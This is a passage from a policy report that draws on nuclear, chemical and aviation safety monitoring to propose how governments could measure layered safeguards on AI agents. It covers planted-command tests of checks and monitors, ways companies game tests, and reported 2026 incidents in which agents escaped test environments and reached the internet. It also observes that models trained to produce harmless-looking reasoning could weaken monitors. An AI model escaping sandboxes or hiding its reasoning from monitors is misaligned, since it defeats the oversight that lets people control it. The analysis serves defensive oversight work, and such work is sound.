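Inspectors found no violation of more than minor significance, so a compliance audit would have rated the plant well. The precursor analysis found a weakness in the plant's design, which had only two safety-grade generators and no neighbouring reactor to draw power from. The NRC then examined eight sample plants and sent the lessons to every reactor operator in *Information Notice 2021-03* (2021). The notice warns about generators and cooling systems that depend on each other to keep working, but does not require plants to change anything.

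The score depends on judgement as well as data. According to slides for the NRC's *Public Meeting to Share Risk Insights* (2021), the first estimate was one in 1,000, the threshold for a significant precursor. The estimate fell after the plant's owner and an industry group commented and the NRC accepted that power could have returned within 24 hours. If operators were five times as likely to make mistakes with the portable equipment, the score would more than double.

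Experience can't settle which estimate is right. The scores of all the precursors from 2015 to 2024 total at most about 3 in 1,000, so even if the NRC had underestimated the risk a hundredfold, a decade without core damage would still have been likely. The scores are more trustworthy for comparing events and finding shared weaknesses than for estimating the probability of disaster.

### A shared database of common causes

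At most plants, two similar safety components never fail together for the same reason. These events are too rare for any one country to learn about all the relevant kinds from its own plants, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* page. Several countries therefore began pooling their records in 1994 (Kreuser and Johanson, 2017, *Recent Insights from the International Common-Cause Failure Data Exchange Project*). The agency, which belongs to the OECD, summarized the project's eighth phase in its *ICDE Project Report* (2025).

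The countries first had to agree on what to count. Their records separate the cause of a failure from the coupling factor, which is the reason it affected several components. Suppose a technician sets four pressure sensors to the same wrong value. The cause is the wrong value, and the coupling factor is that one person set all four using one procedure. Correcting the value repairs the sensors, while having a second technician set two of them makes the next mistake less likely to disable all four. The records also cover components that were only degraded, and the size of the groups in which failures occurred. Analysts need the group sizes to estimate shared failure rates such as the beta factor.

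Confidentiality encourages plants and regulators to contribute, but limits what outsiders can check. ICDE divides its documents into three levels of confidentiality, and only the first is public. The database also contains little information about shared faults that nobody has experienced yet.

### Paired indicators for chemical plants

*Developing process safety indicators*, a 2006 guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, sets out six steps to help chemical companies notice weak safeguards without waiting for an accident. Companies identify the systems that control each major risk, decide what result each system should achieve, and find the parts that matter most to that result. They give each system a leading indicator, such as whether staff test it on time, and a lagging indicator, such as how often it fails.

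| Safeguard | Leading indicator | Lagging indicator |
|---|---|---|
| High-level alarm on a storage tank | Share of alarm tests completed on time | Times the liquid passed the alarm level without an alarm |
| Pressure relief valves | Share of valves inspected on time | Valves that did not open at the right pressure |
| The coding agent's log monitor | Share of alerts read within an hour | Harmful actions discovered later that nobody had stopped |

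Having both indicators is most useful when they disagree. If staff test the tank alarm on time but the liquid still rises past it without setting it off, the test probably doesn't detect the fault. If tests are months overdue and nothing has gone wrong, the company may have been lucky.

IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, points out that leading indicators do not predict accidents. People can also do the measured task badly, for example by rushing a test and signing it off. Whewell (2012), in *Performance Indicators*, a regulator's view of offshore safety, argues that companies can't copy a standard list of indicators for major accidents and have to base them on their own processes and risks.

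### The injury rate at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tall distillation tower. Flammable liquid escaped from a nearby stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The tower's level gauge had given a false reading and a backup alarm had not sounded, so two safeguards against overfilling failed together.

The refinery's low rate of personal injuries had reassured BP's managers. Most workplace injuries come from falls, cuts and similar accidents, which a company can reduce with handrails and gloves without repairing any gauges. These injuries are also common enough that reducing them can produce an impressive-looking trend.

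An inquiry led by former US Secretary of State James Baker criticised BP for relying on lagging indicators. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety*, accepts that BP did so but argues that the problem was instead that the injury rate measured the wrong hazard. A leading indicator of personal safety, such as the share of workers wearing helmets, would have had the same fault.

The refinery's history supports Hopkins, because suitable lagging indicators were available. The US Chemical Safety Board found that operators had run the tower above the range of its gauge in most of the recent start-ups, and that the same stack had released flammable vapour in eight earlier incidents since 1994. Counting either type of event would have given a warning about the safeguards that later failed.

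Some managers had expected the injury rate to give this warning because of the "accident triangle", the theory that many minor accidents underlie each serious one. Whewell considers the theory irrelevant to controlling major accidents. The absence of explosions was not reassuring either, because a refinery with decayed safeguards can go years without an explosion.

### Green ratings at Davis-Besse

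Staff at Davis-Besse were looking at the right hazard but missed the fault. In March 2002, workers found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the reactor vessel's steel lid. Acid in water leaking from a cracked tube, or nozzle, had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the cooling water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. The NRC later estimated that the reactor could have run another two to 13 months before the lid failed.

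The NRC introduced a colour-coded system for rating plants in April 2000, and the Davis-Besse plant received only green, the best rating, until workers found the cavity. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, explains how this happened.

One indicator was the rate at which water leaked from the cooling system. The NRC allowed up to one gallon a minute from unidentified sources, a limit it had set in 1973 to suit the best technology then available. The cracked nozzle probably leaked about 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit. The NRC also forbade any leak from the vessel itself, but staff couldn't enforce that rule without knowing where the water came from.

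Comparing the plant's leakage with its own past levels would have worked better. Unidentified leakage had been about 0.06 gallons a minute or less until mid-1998, when it rose as high as 0.8. A faulty relief valve caused most of the rise and masked the smaller leak. After workers repaired the valve in 1999, leakage settled at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute, roughly three times the old level. Daily measurements were imprecise, so one high reading would have been weak evidence of a leak, but the rate stayed high for years.

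Other clues came from outside the indicators. Staff had seldom needed to clean the building's air coolers before 1998, but between late 1998 and May 2001 they cleared acid deposits from the coolers 28 times. Radiation monitor filters, which normally needed replacing once a month, clogged hundreds of times and contained rust. The plant made the cleaning a routine job even though the need for it was a sign of trouble.

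Two NRC inspectors at the plant knew about these signs but didn't know that together the signs could mean a corroding lid. Under the new rating system, inspection reports left out matters that seemed minor. The plant also got fewer inspections because it had a reputation as a good performer. In this way, the green ratings helped hide the evidence that would have changed them.

According to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the industry and the NRC had considered this type of corrosion in 1993 and judged it unlikely because they expected someone to detect the leak first. Nobody then made sure that leak detection was sensitive enough to justify that assumption.

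The NRC's risk estimate had a similar gap. In late 2001, cracks at another plant led staff to draft an order to shut Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of the year. The owner wanted to wait until its refuelling stop in March. NRC staff put the chance of a nozzle failure causing a serious leak at one in 50 a year, and the chance that such a leak would damage the core at one in 370. Together, these give a risk of core damage of about one in 18,500 a year. That was above the level the NRC normally accepted, but it agreed to let the plant run until mid-February. The calculation covered a broken nozzle but left out the danger from the cavity in the lid. GAO's consultants also thought that a proper analysis of the uncertainty would have shown that the estimate was of questionable value.

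The precursor programme could score the corrosion only after workers had found it. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019) still listed Davis-Besse as the latest significant precursor. *Plans for Addressing the Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Recommendations* (Santos, 2003) describes planned improvements to the monitoring, including reviewing the leakage limit and looking for ways to detect damage before a leak begins. The NRC rejected GAO's recommendation to look for early signs of declining safety at plants because it thought this would involve a regulator in managing them. That worry is reasonable, but a regulator can track how often a plant cleans its filters without managing the plant.

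### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to spread such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and hazards to NASA, which doesn't punish anyone. NASA's analysts remove the names, alert the authorities to urgent hazards and put many of the reports in a public database. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

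The system has collected about two million reports, some of which explain things no instrument could record, such as why a crew misread a chart. But reporting is voluntary, so the counts do not show how often a problem occurs. If 25 crews report the same confusing runway sign, at least 25 crews had trouble with it, but the true number could be far higher.

Collecting many reports of near misses does not guarantee that anyone will act on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found that between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and commercial aircraft there had come within about 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other 85 times. The data also included the number of flights, about 944,000, so analysts could have calculated a rate,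 but the helicopter route stayed open until the collision.

### Which methods suit AI

Paired indicators transfer to AI most easily because they don't need a long history or a stable design. A company can choose new ones whenever it changes its model. It should base each limit on the smallest fault that can do serious damage, which the leak limit at Davis-Besse did not reflect. It should also compare each figure with earlier values of the same indicator.

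AI developers could also repeat the mistake made at Texas City. Rude or inaccurate answers are common, so a company can measure them daily and show steady improvement. But a fall in their number is little evidence that the filter for biological weapons still works.

Precursor analysis applies partly to AI safeguards. The NRC can use decades of data on diesel generators because a generator fails in much the same ways from year to year, whereas old figures for an AI safeguard may describe a model nobody uses any more. But AI developers can replace the missing history with experiments because an agent's run, unlike the Iowa storm, can be repeated. A developer can restart the agent from a point in its transcript many times, as Anthropic did after its 2026 incidents, and count how often it causes harm.

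Suppose the coding agent's automatic check allows a harmful command, and a responder stops it in time. In the safety case, the log monitor flags 60% of such commands and responders stop 90% of those, so the chance that the other layers would have failed was 1 − 0.6 × 0.9, or 46%. After the company installs the faster model, responders stop only 10% of flagged commands in time, and the same near miss scores 94%. The increase would show that the company had come to depend mostly on luck, whereas an incident log would list only two harmless events.

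This calculation is less reliable when people attack the system deliberately. Unlike a storm, an attacker can look for weak points and try a different method after a failure. If the remaining layers would let through one attempt in 100, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The score has to include the number of attempts, which the company often won't know. Unknown kinds of failure are also a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear power. Davis-Besse shows that nuclear analysts can leave out an important path to failure even in a machine whose parts they can list, and nobody has a comparable list of the ways an AI model can misbehave. The scores can help a company decide which near miss to investigate first, but they should not be used to claim that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million.

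A common-cause database for AI would lose most of its value for estimating failure rates. The United States had 104 licensed reactors when GAO wrote its report, each with its own equipment and staff. Only a few developers run the leading AI models. Each may run millions of copies, but these do not count as separate units because they all share the model's weaknesses. Joint failure rates from one generation of models may also not hold for the next. Descriptions of the failures would remain useful for longer. A record that one package repository undermined two barriers at OpenAI would help another developer check its own barriers, however often such failures occur.

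The small number of developers also makes confidential reporting harder. A pilot's report is hard to trace among thousands of crews, but an unnamed report of an unusual incident at an AI company might still point to a team of five people. In that case, legal protection for the reporter would matter more than anonymity. Outside testers, contractors and business customers are more numerous, so a system open to them could better conceal its sources and collect reports from several companies. Attackers will not report their own successes, so such a system would mostly help with accidents and misbehaving AI agents.

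The NRC also has powers that most AI regulators lack, including inspectors based at every plant. Access alone was not enough at Davis-Besse, where the two inspectors had seen the evidence for years. They also needed to know what the rust meant and to be able to report it to someone who could stop the reactor.

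## How governments can build the evidence base

A government that wants to judge AI safeguards would need legal powers to obtain data, common definitions, staff who can test systems and analyse results, a secure place to combine records from several companies, and a duty to act on what it finds. These build on each other. Skilled analysts, for instance, can do little with figures that every company calculates differently.

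### From legal powers to a duty to act

Developers mostly publish totals, such as the number of accounts they have banned, that don't give a miss rate. A government therefore needs the power to ask for specific figures, inspect the logs behind them, and test a model both with and without its safeguards. It also has to tell companies in advance what to keep, because it can't inspect logs that have been deleted. The power should also cover suppliers. A law that applied only to developers would not have covered Irregular, which ran the test environments in several of the 2026 incidents.

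Figures from different companies are comparable only if the companies count the same things. In Yang's experiment, GPT-5.5's miss rate was seven times as high when referrals to a human were counted as misses rather than catches, so two companies using that model could truthfully report very different figures.

A recent British statistic has a similar weakness. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November 2026 that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*. After an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, officials inferred from its speed and nature that the attackers had used AI. If more organisations now make that inference, the count would rise even if attackers' behaviour had not changed. A jump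 this large probably reflects some real increase, but nobody can tell how much without a written test for what counts as AI-assisted.

Governments need staff who can run tests themselves, or they will struggle to tell whether a safeguard layer works or has only been described well. People with these skills are expensive, but governments can hire them. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, and with attracting leading technical staff despite paying less than companies do.

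Combining records can expose a fault that no single company could detect. Suppose ten companies buy the same automatic check, and an update raises its miss rate from 5% to 7%. If each company plants 200 harmful commands a month, it would expect 10 misses a month before the update and 14 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all ten companies, monthly misses would rise from 100 to 140, and chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. To find the fault, the government would need to know which companies use the check and when the supplier updated it.

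Finally, somebody has to respond to the findings. The law could give a named official 30 days to answer each serious finding, either by ordering a change, which need not be a shutdown, or by explaining in writing why none is needed. Later investigators could then examine that explanation. They have no such explanation for OpenAI's decision to let its agents' run continue on 27 June.

### Connecting incidents to use

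Incident reports become much more useful when a government can connect them to usage data. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein et al., 2024) proposes linking three kinds of information: which products contain a model and how much people use it, how people use each application, and what incidents and other effects follow.

Suppose a regulator receives 30 incident reports in a year from hospitals and 30 from banks. If AI agents carried out four million tasks in the hospitals and one million in the banks, the rates are 7.5 and 30 incidents per million tasks. Now suppose that 24 of the bank incidents involved one model, which handled 400,000 of the banks' tasks. That model's rate was 60 per million, compared with 10 for the banks' other models. The regulator now knows where to look first, which it could not have learned from a total of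 60 incidents. It also needs to know what each application was for, because the banks may have given that model riskier work.

These links work only if every report names the model, its version and the application. Stein and colleagues recommend that governments start with incident reporting tied to AI use, then set up ways to collect other data, request specific figures from companies and build the capacity to analyse them. They cite a precedent: Britain's Office for National Statistics receives anonymised payment data from providers. A survey may be enough for some coarse measures, without data from companies. Stein and colleagues also want more datasets like WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations that users agreed to share. Volunteers are unlikely to include many attackers, so a government would learn more from such datasets about ordinary use than about misuse.

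The paper does not establish which monitoring methods work best. Before spending heavily, a government could test this by planting a known fault in one company's safeguards, with the company's consent, and checking whether government analysts can find the fault from the data they receive.

### A reporting plan for the coding agent

The routine data a regulator needs from the coding company would fit on one page. The limits for the check, the monitor, the responders and the whole system come from the company's safety case.

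| Layer | Indicator | Who holds the data | Who should receive it | How often | What triggers a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Share of planted harmful tasks the model declines, by language | The model's developer | The regulator and the developer's business customers | With every new version | A drop of 5 percentage points in any language |
| Test environment | Attempts to reach the internet from inside, directly and through shared services | The coding company | The company's security team, and the regulator if one succeeds | Every hour, with any success reported within a day | Any success |
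| Automatic check | Share of planted commands it lets through | The coding company and the check's supplier | The regulator | Monthly, and after every update | Above 7% |
| Log monitor | Share it flags among planted commands that get past the check | The coding company | The regulator | Monthly, and after every change to the check | Below 55% |
| Responders to the log monitor | Share of flagged planted commands they stop in time | The coding company | The regulator | Monthly, including nights and weekends | Below 80% |
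| All layers together | Share of planted commands that do damage | An outside tester | The regulator, with a yearly summary for the public | Twice a year, and after any change of model | Above 4% |

The company should report counts, such as 11 misses out of 200, instead of percentages alone. The regulator can then combine them with other companies' counts and work out how much of a change could be due to chance. The limits also have to suit the number of tests. If a model usually declines 95% of harmful tasks, chance would almost never produce a five-point drop with 500 tasks in each language, but it often would with only 50.

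The test of all the layers together catches problems that no single team is responsible for. Based on the safety case's figures, an outside tester who planted 1,000 commands would expect about 23 to do damage before the company installed its faster model and 47 afterwards. The number doing damage would exceed the limit of 40 in about five out of six tests run after the change, but almost never in tests run before it.

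Developers should send refusal figures to their customers as well as the regulator, because customers rely on those figures in their own safety cases. The coding company can't know that its agent has become easier to misuse in Swahili unless the developer tells it. Crossing a limit should trigger a review rather than an automatic fine, since a company that expects a fine will be tempted to test less often or choose easier commands.

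### Government powers in late 2026

The EU's AI Office can already demand documents and evaluate models itself. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restrict or recall a model. These powers may not cover models in testing. Requesting documents after an incident also differs from collecting monthly indicators, which could show that a layer was weakening before the incident.

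Britain has the expertise, but AISI cannot compel any company to share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that its access to models before release has been under threat. In 2024, Computer Weekly reported that another committee of MPs was already concerned by suggestions that the institute had not received the unreleased models companies had promised.

The US government also depends on cooperation. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give officials access to a very capable model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify,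 using a classified benchmark of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. This benchmark tests what a model can do, so a government needs different tests to learn whether the safeguards around it work. A review before release also can't detect drift afterwards.

The administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 29 September, six AI companies signed a one-page pledge at the White House, promising internal controls, a team to check that those controls work, and outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that President Trump described the approach as "self-policing". A new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

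The federal testing body, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's, and it has no permanent leader. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* reports that CAISSI has stopped publishing its research and that officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will influence the findings, while others think the connection could bring CAISSI more money and attention. If CAISSI published its test methods and results, outsiders could judge which side is right.

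| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Can require it in some circumstances | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Power to stop a model | Yes, through the European Commission | None | None |
| Publication | No routine duty to publish incident reports | Publishes selected results | Has stopped publishing its research |

Other governments plan to go further. Australia announced on 10 November that it would require developers of the most advanced models to allow independent evaluation and report incidents promptly, and would create a new regulator to enforce the rules. A parliamentary committee then proposed giving evaluators "employee-like access" inside the companies, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

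California's governor published recommendations on 18 November that include safety standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's development, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. The state has also passed laws creating a framework for independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). At the federal level, Wiblin sees signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress could win enough votes to override a presidential veto, but is less sure of this than of support for stronger security against theft (*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*).

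Countries have also tested models together. Before Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, the British and American institutes jointly evaluated the model, including its safeguards, and published the results. Ten other countries now have similar bodies, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Joint tests let a small country see results it could not obtain alone, but they give no country a right of access to models. They also become less useful to everyone else if a partner stops publishing.

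### The Commons committee's proposals

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee dated 18 November, identifies ten gaps in Britain's safeguards against AI risks. In October, the committee had heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who left over safety concerns. It immediately put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, as it explained in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

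The committee values AISI's work but points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The third problem would remain even if every company gave AISI full access, because AISI couldn't stop a company from going ahead.

The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* gives the main recommendations on independent verification. Developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but each company sets its own threshold and judges its own compliance. The committee wants developers of designated high-risk systems to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access. It also wants a new assessment whenever a system's capabilities, safeguards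 or use change materially.

This last requirement would directly address misaligned layers. The coding company would have to reassess its safeguards when it installed the faster model, even though the safeguards themselves had not changed. The requirement's effect would depend largely on how the law defines a material change. A supplier's small update to the automatic check might not seem to qualify, yet it could double the miss rate. The indicators could help, since crossing a limit would prompt a reassessment even if no one had thought the change important.

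Mandatory incident reporting would include near misses, which EU and Californian law mostly leave out. The committee would have ministers decide which risks society should accept, AISI supply technical evidence, and a new regulator enforce the rules. The regulator could require independent verification, pause dangerous training or tests, block a release and suspend a service. Covering training and tests is important because most of the 2026 break-ins began there.

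A British law would have limited reach because, as the committee acknowledges, most developers of the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China. Britain could make access a condition of selling to British customers, but developers might then delay their British releases. A threat to delay is more credible against one medium-sized country than against several acting together.

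Burnham's evidence to MPs on 30 November covered some of the same ground as the select committee, though it was not a formal reply, which governments normally have two months to give. Burnham wants an international agreement under which developers report incidents swiftly and independent experts check how they manage risks. The aim is for G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and has offered companies AISI's help with independent evaluation. Access remains voluntary under that offer. The select committee had warned that pursuing an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

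### Who tests, who enforces and who sees the results

Voluntary access can be quick and friendly, but produces a biased sample. Suppose five of eight developers cooperate and their safeguards miss an average of 4% of attacks, while the safeguards of the three that refuse miss an average of 20%. The government would measure an average miss rate of 4%, although the average across all eight is 10%. Companies can also withdraw access after an embarrassing result, which gives testers a reason to soften their findings.

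Under compulsory access, by contrast, a company may supply only what the law requires. METR's researchers obtained their most useful transcripts from OpenAI by explaining why the first set was inadequate, and a lawyer answering a formal demand might have been less willing to help. It is probably best to require a minimum, such as the figures in the coding company's table, and rely on voluntary cooperation for deeper research. The two kinds of access may also differ less than they seem to. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* suggests that American developers may find it hard to refuse a voluntary review, because refusing could harm their reputation and invite national security scrutiny.

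It is less obvious whether the body that tests models should also enforce the rules. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* calls for a single British regulator to set policy, monitor performance and ensure enforcement. Such a regulator could act on a finding without first persuading another body. But engineers will speak more freely to someone who can't fine their employer, and the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that AISI should stay out of regulation because enforcement would threaten its status as a trusted technical body.

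Investigators should also be separate from the regulator because they sometimes find that the regulator was at fault, as Congress's auditors did at Davis-Besse, and people rarely investigate their own mistakes well. In American aviation, one agency writes the rules and another investigates accidents. Separation causes delay, so the regulator should have to respond to the investigator's findings by a fixed date.

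Australia's parliamentary committee proposes requiring companies to tell certain authorities about potential unauthorised activity, but barring regulators from using that information to impose penalties. Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on what they found. The proposal resembles GovAI's proposed safe harbour, except that reporting would be compulsory. Its success would depend on whether courts could tell independent evidence from evidence that originated in a company's report.

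Some findings have to stay confidential, such as a working jailbreak or the location of an unrepaired flaw, but a layer's miss rate can be published. Customers need it to plan their own safeguards, and attackers gain little from knowing that a filter misses 5% of requests without knowing which ones. Publishing also exposes the government's own work to criticism. With a secret framework and a classified threshold, outsiders can't tell whether American officials are testing the right things, or whether they have tested a particular model at all.

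Sharing data between countries would help them study rare failures, as exchanging records of common-cause failures did in the nuclear industry. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues argue that countries and companies can share much safety research with little or no loss of competitive advantage, except where it involves sensitive intellectual property. Raw logs are harder to share because they may contain personal data and commercial secrets. Governments could instead exchange test methods, along with counts and descriptions of failures, and keep the logs in their own countries.

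The Australian committee suggests that developers abroad could meet its requirements through the network of AI safety institutes. This would save developers from repeating similar tests in each country, but every country that relied on one institute's results would miss the failures its method missed. At least two institutes should design their tests independently and compare which failures each one finds.

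### Cost, secrecy and gaming

Most of the coding company's indicators are inexpensive to measure. Checking 400 planted commands a month at 15 minutes each would take 100 hours of staff time, which is modest for a company whose agent issues a million commands a day. Outside tests of all the layers cost more, and the burden is heavier for small companies. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* points out that the richest developers can most easily afford expensive testing, so strict rules may protect them from competitors. OpenAI supports mandatory requirements and argues for focusing them on the largest AI companies. That would reduce the burden on small companies, but a small company that runs agents in hospitals can still do serious harm. It would be fairer to base the amount of testing on the damage a system could do than on the size of its developer.

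Trade secrets are a stronger objection to giving officials model weights or training methods than to giving them counts of misses. The American order promises to protect intellectual property and guard against theft by insiders, but leaves the details for later. Evaluators can often avoid the problem by working on the company's premises and taking away only their results.

A central store of every company's weaknesses would attract attackers, and the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions shows that governments are targets too. But the store can be small. To detect the faulty update shared by ten companies, analysts needed only the name and version of the check, the dates of the tests, and the number of commands planted and missed. Companies can keep conversations, attack methods and account details to themselves until a specific investigation requires them.

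Officials could also misuse the data. The executive order lets the government help choose which partners get early access to powerful models, and an analyst at the Cato Institute, quoted by Tom's Hardware, warned that officials could use this power against companies in conflict with the administration. Any regulator with broad access and discretion poses the same risk. Laws can reduce it by listing the permitted uses of the data, requiring a record of who views it, and letting companies challenge decisions in court.

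Companies will also try to improve their scores without improving their safeguards. A supplier that knows the test commands can train its check to recognise those and little else. To detect this, the regulator could write 400 commands, give companies a random half and keep the rest secret. Because the split is random, the two halves should be about equally hard. If the check misses 4 of the 200 known commands and 24 of the 200 secret ones, the difference is very unlikely to be luck. The regulator has to replace the secret commands after using them, since companies can copy them from their logs.

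Companies can also game a test by putting their best responders on duty when they know its date, so some tests should be unannounced. Pairing indicators also helps. For example, measuring false alarms alongside misses can reveal that a check has a low miss rate only because it blocks nearly everything. These remedies won't eliminate gaming, and testers should expect each indicator to become less informative as companies adapt to it.

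### Acting before the evidence arrives

Building such a system could take governments years, and people disagree about how much to regulate in the meantime. Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that scientific understanding should guide AI policy, and that policy should help produce evidence faster. They favour measures such as testing before release, more disclosure by companies, monitoring of harm after release, and legal protection for outside researchers.

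*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that requiring a very high standard of proof before regulating leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, because harms that are easy to measure or have already happened leave more evidence than new ones. It also notes that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more research to delay regulation.

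The history of industries asking for evidence in bad faith shows why it matters who controls the evidence, though it does not show that AI companies are doing the same or that a particular rule would work. An AI developer holds most of the data on how its safeguards perform. If a government must prove that safeguards are failing before it can demand that data, it may never be able to prove it. Casper and colleagues therefore conclude that the first aim of regulation should be to help people identify and study AI risks, and they list 15 goals toward that aim.

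The two papers agree more than their titles suggest, since both want governments to require more disclosure and testing. Their disagreement over rules that tell developers how to build or run their systems is harder to resolve. One argument for waiting is that early rules can lock in bad methods. For example, a law that penalised developers whenever a model wrote harmful-looking reasoning might have seemed sensible a few years ago. Developers could have complied by training models to produce harmless-looking reasoning, which would have weakened their own monitors.

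Rules can also stay in force long after the technology they were written for has changed. The NRC's 1973 limit on reactor leaks still applied at Davis-Besse almost 30 years later. AI changes much faster than nuclear reactors, so a detailed rule could be obsolete before it takes effect. The Trump administration objects more broadly, citing innovation in its June order as a reason to avoid "overly burdensome regulation", so the framework it sets up is voluntary. A rule that delays a useful medical system can also lead to deaths that will not appear in incident reports.

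These arguments are much weaker against rules that only require companies to record and report. If a reporting rule turns out to be useless, the government can repeal it, and the companies will have wasted some staff time. The lack of such a rule is harder to fix later, because nobody can measure a safeguard's 2026 miss rate once the developer has replaced the model and deleted the logs. Even governments that want to wait before making stricter rules need figures from before those rules to tell whether the rules helped.

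Stricter measures should require stronger evidence, but measures that are easy to reverse can require less. A regulator might pause a test for two days because a single agent has reached the internet, but it should need far more evidence to ban a product permanently. An expiry date would reduce the risk of locking in a bad rule, since the government would have to use the data collected so far to show that the rule was still worth keeping.

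Before an open-weight model is released, it makes sense for governments to require evidence from the developer about how easily users can remove its safeguards, even if the tests are imperfect and delay the release by a few weeks. A developer can suspend a faulty service in an afternoon, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so evidence requested only after incidents would come too late to affect the release.
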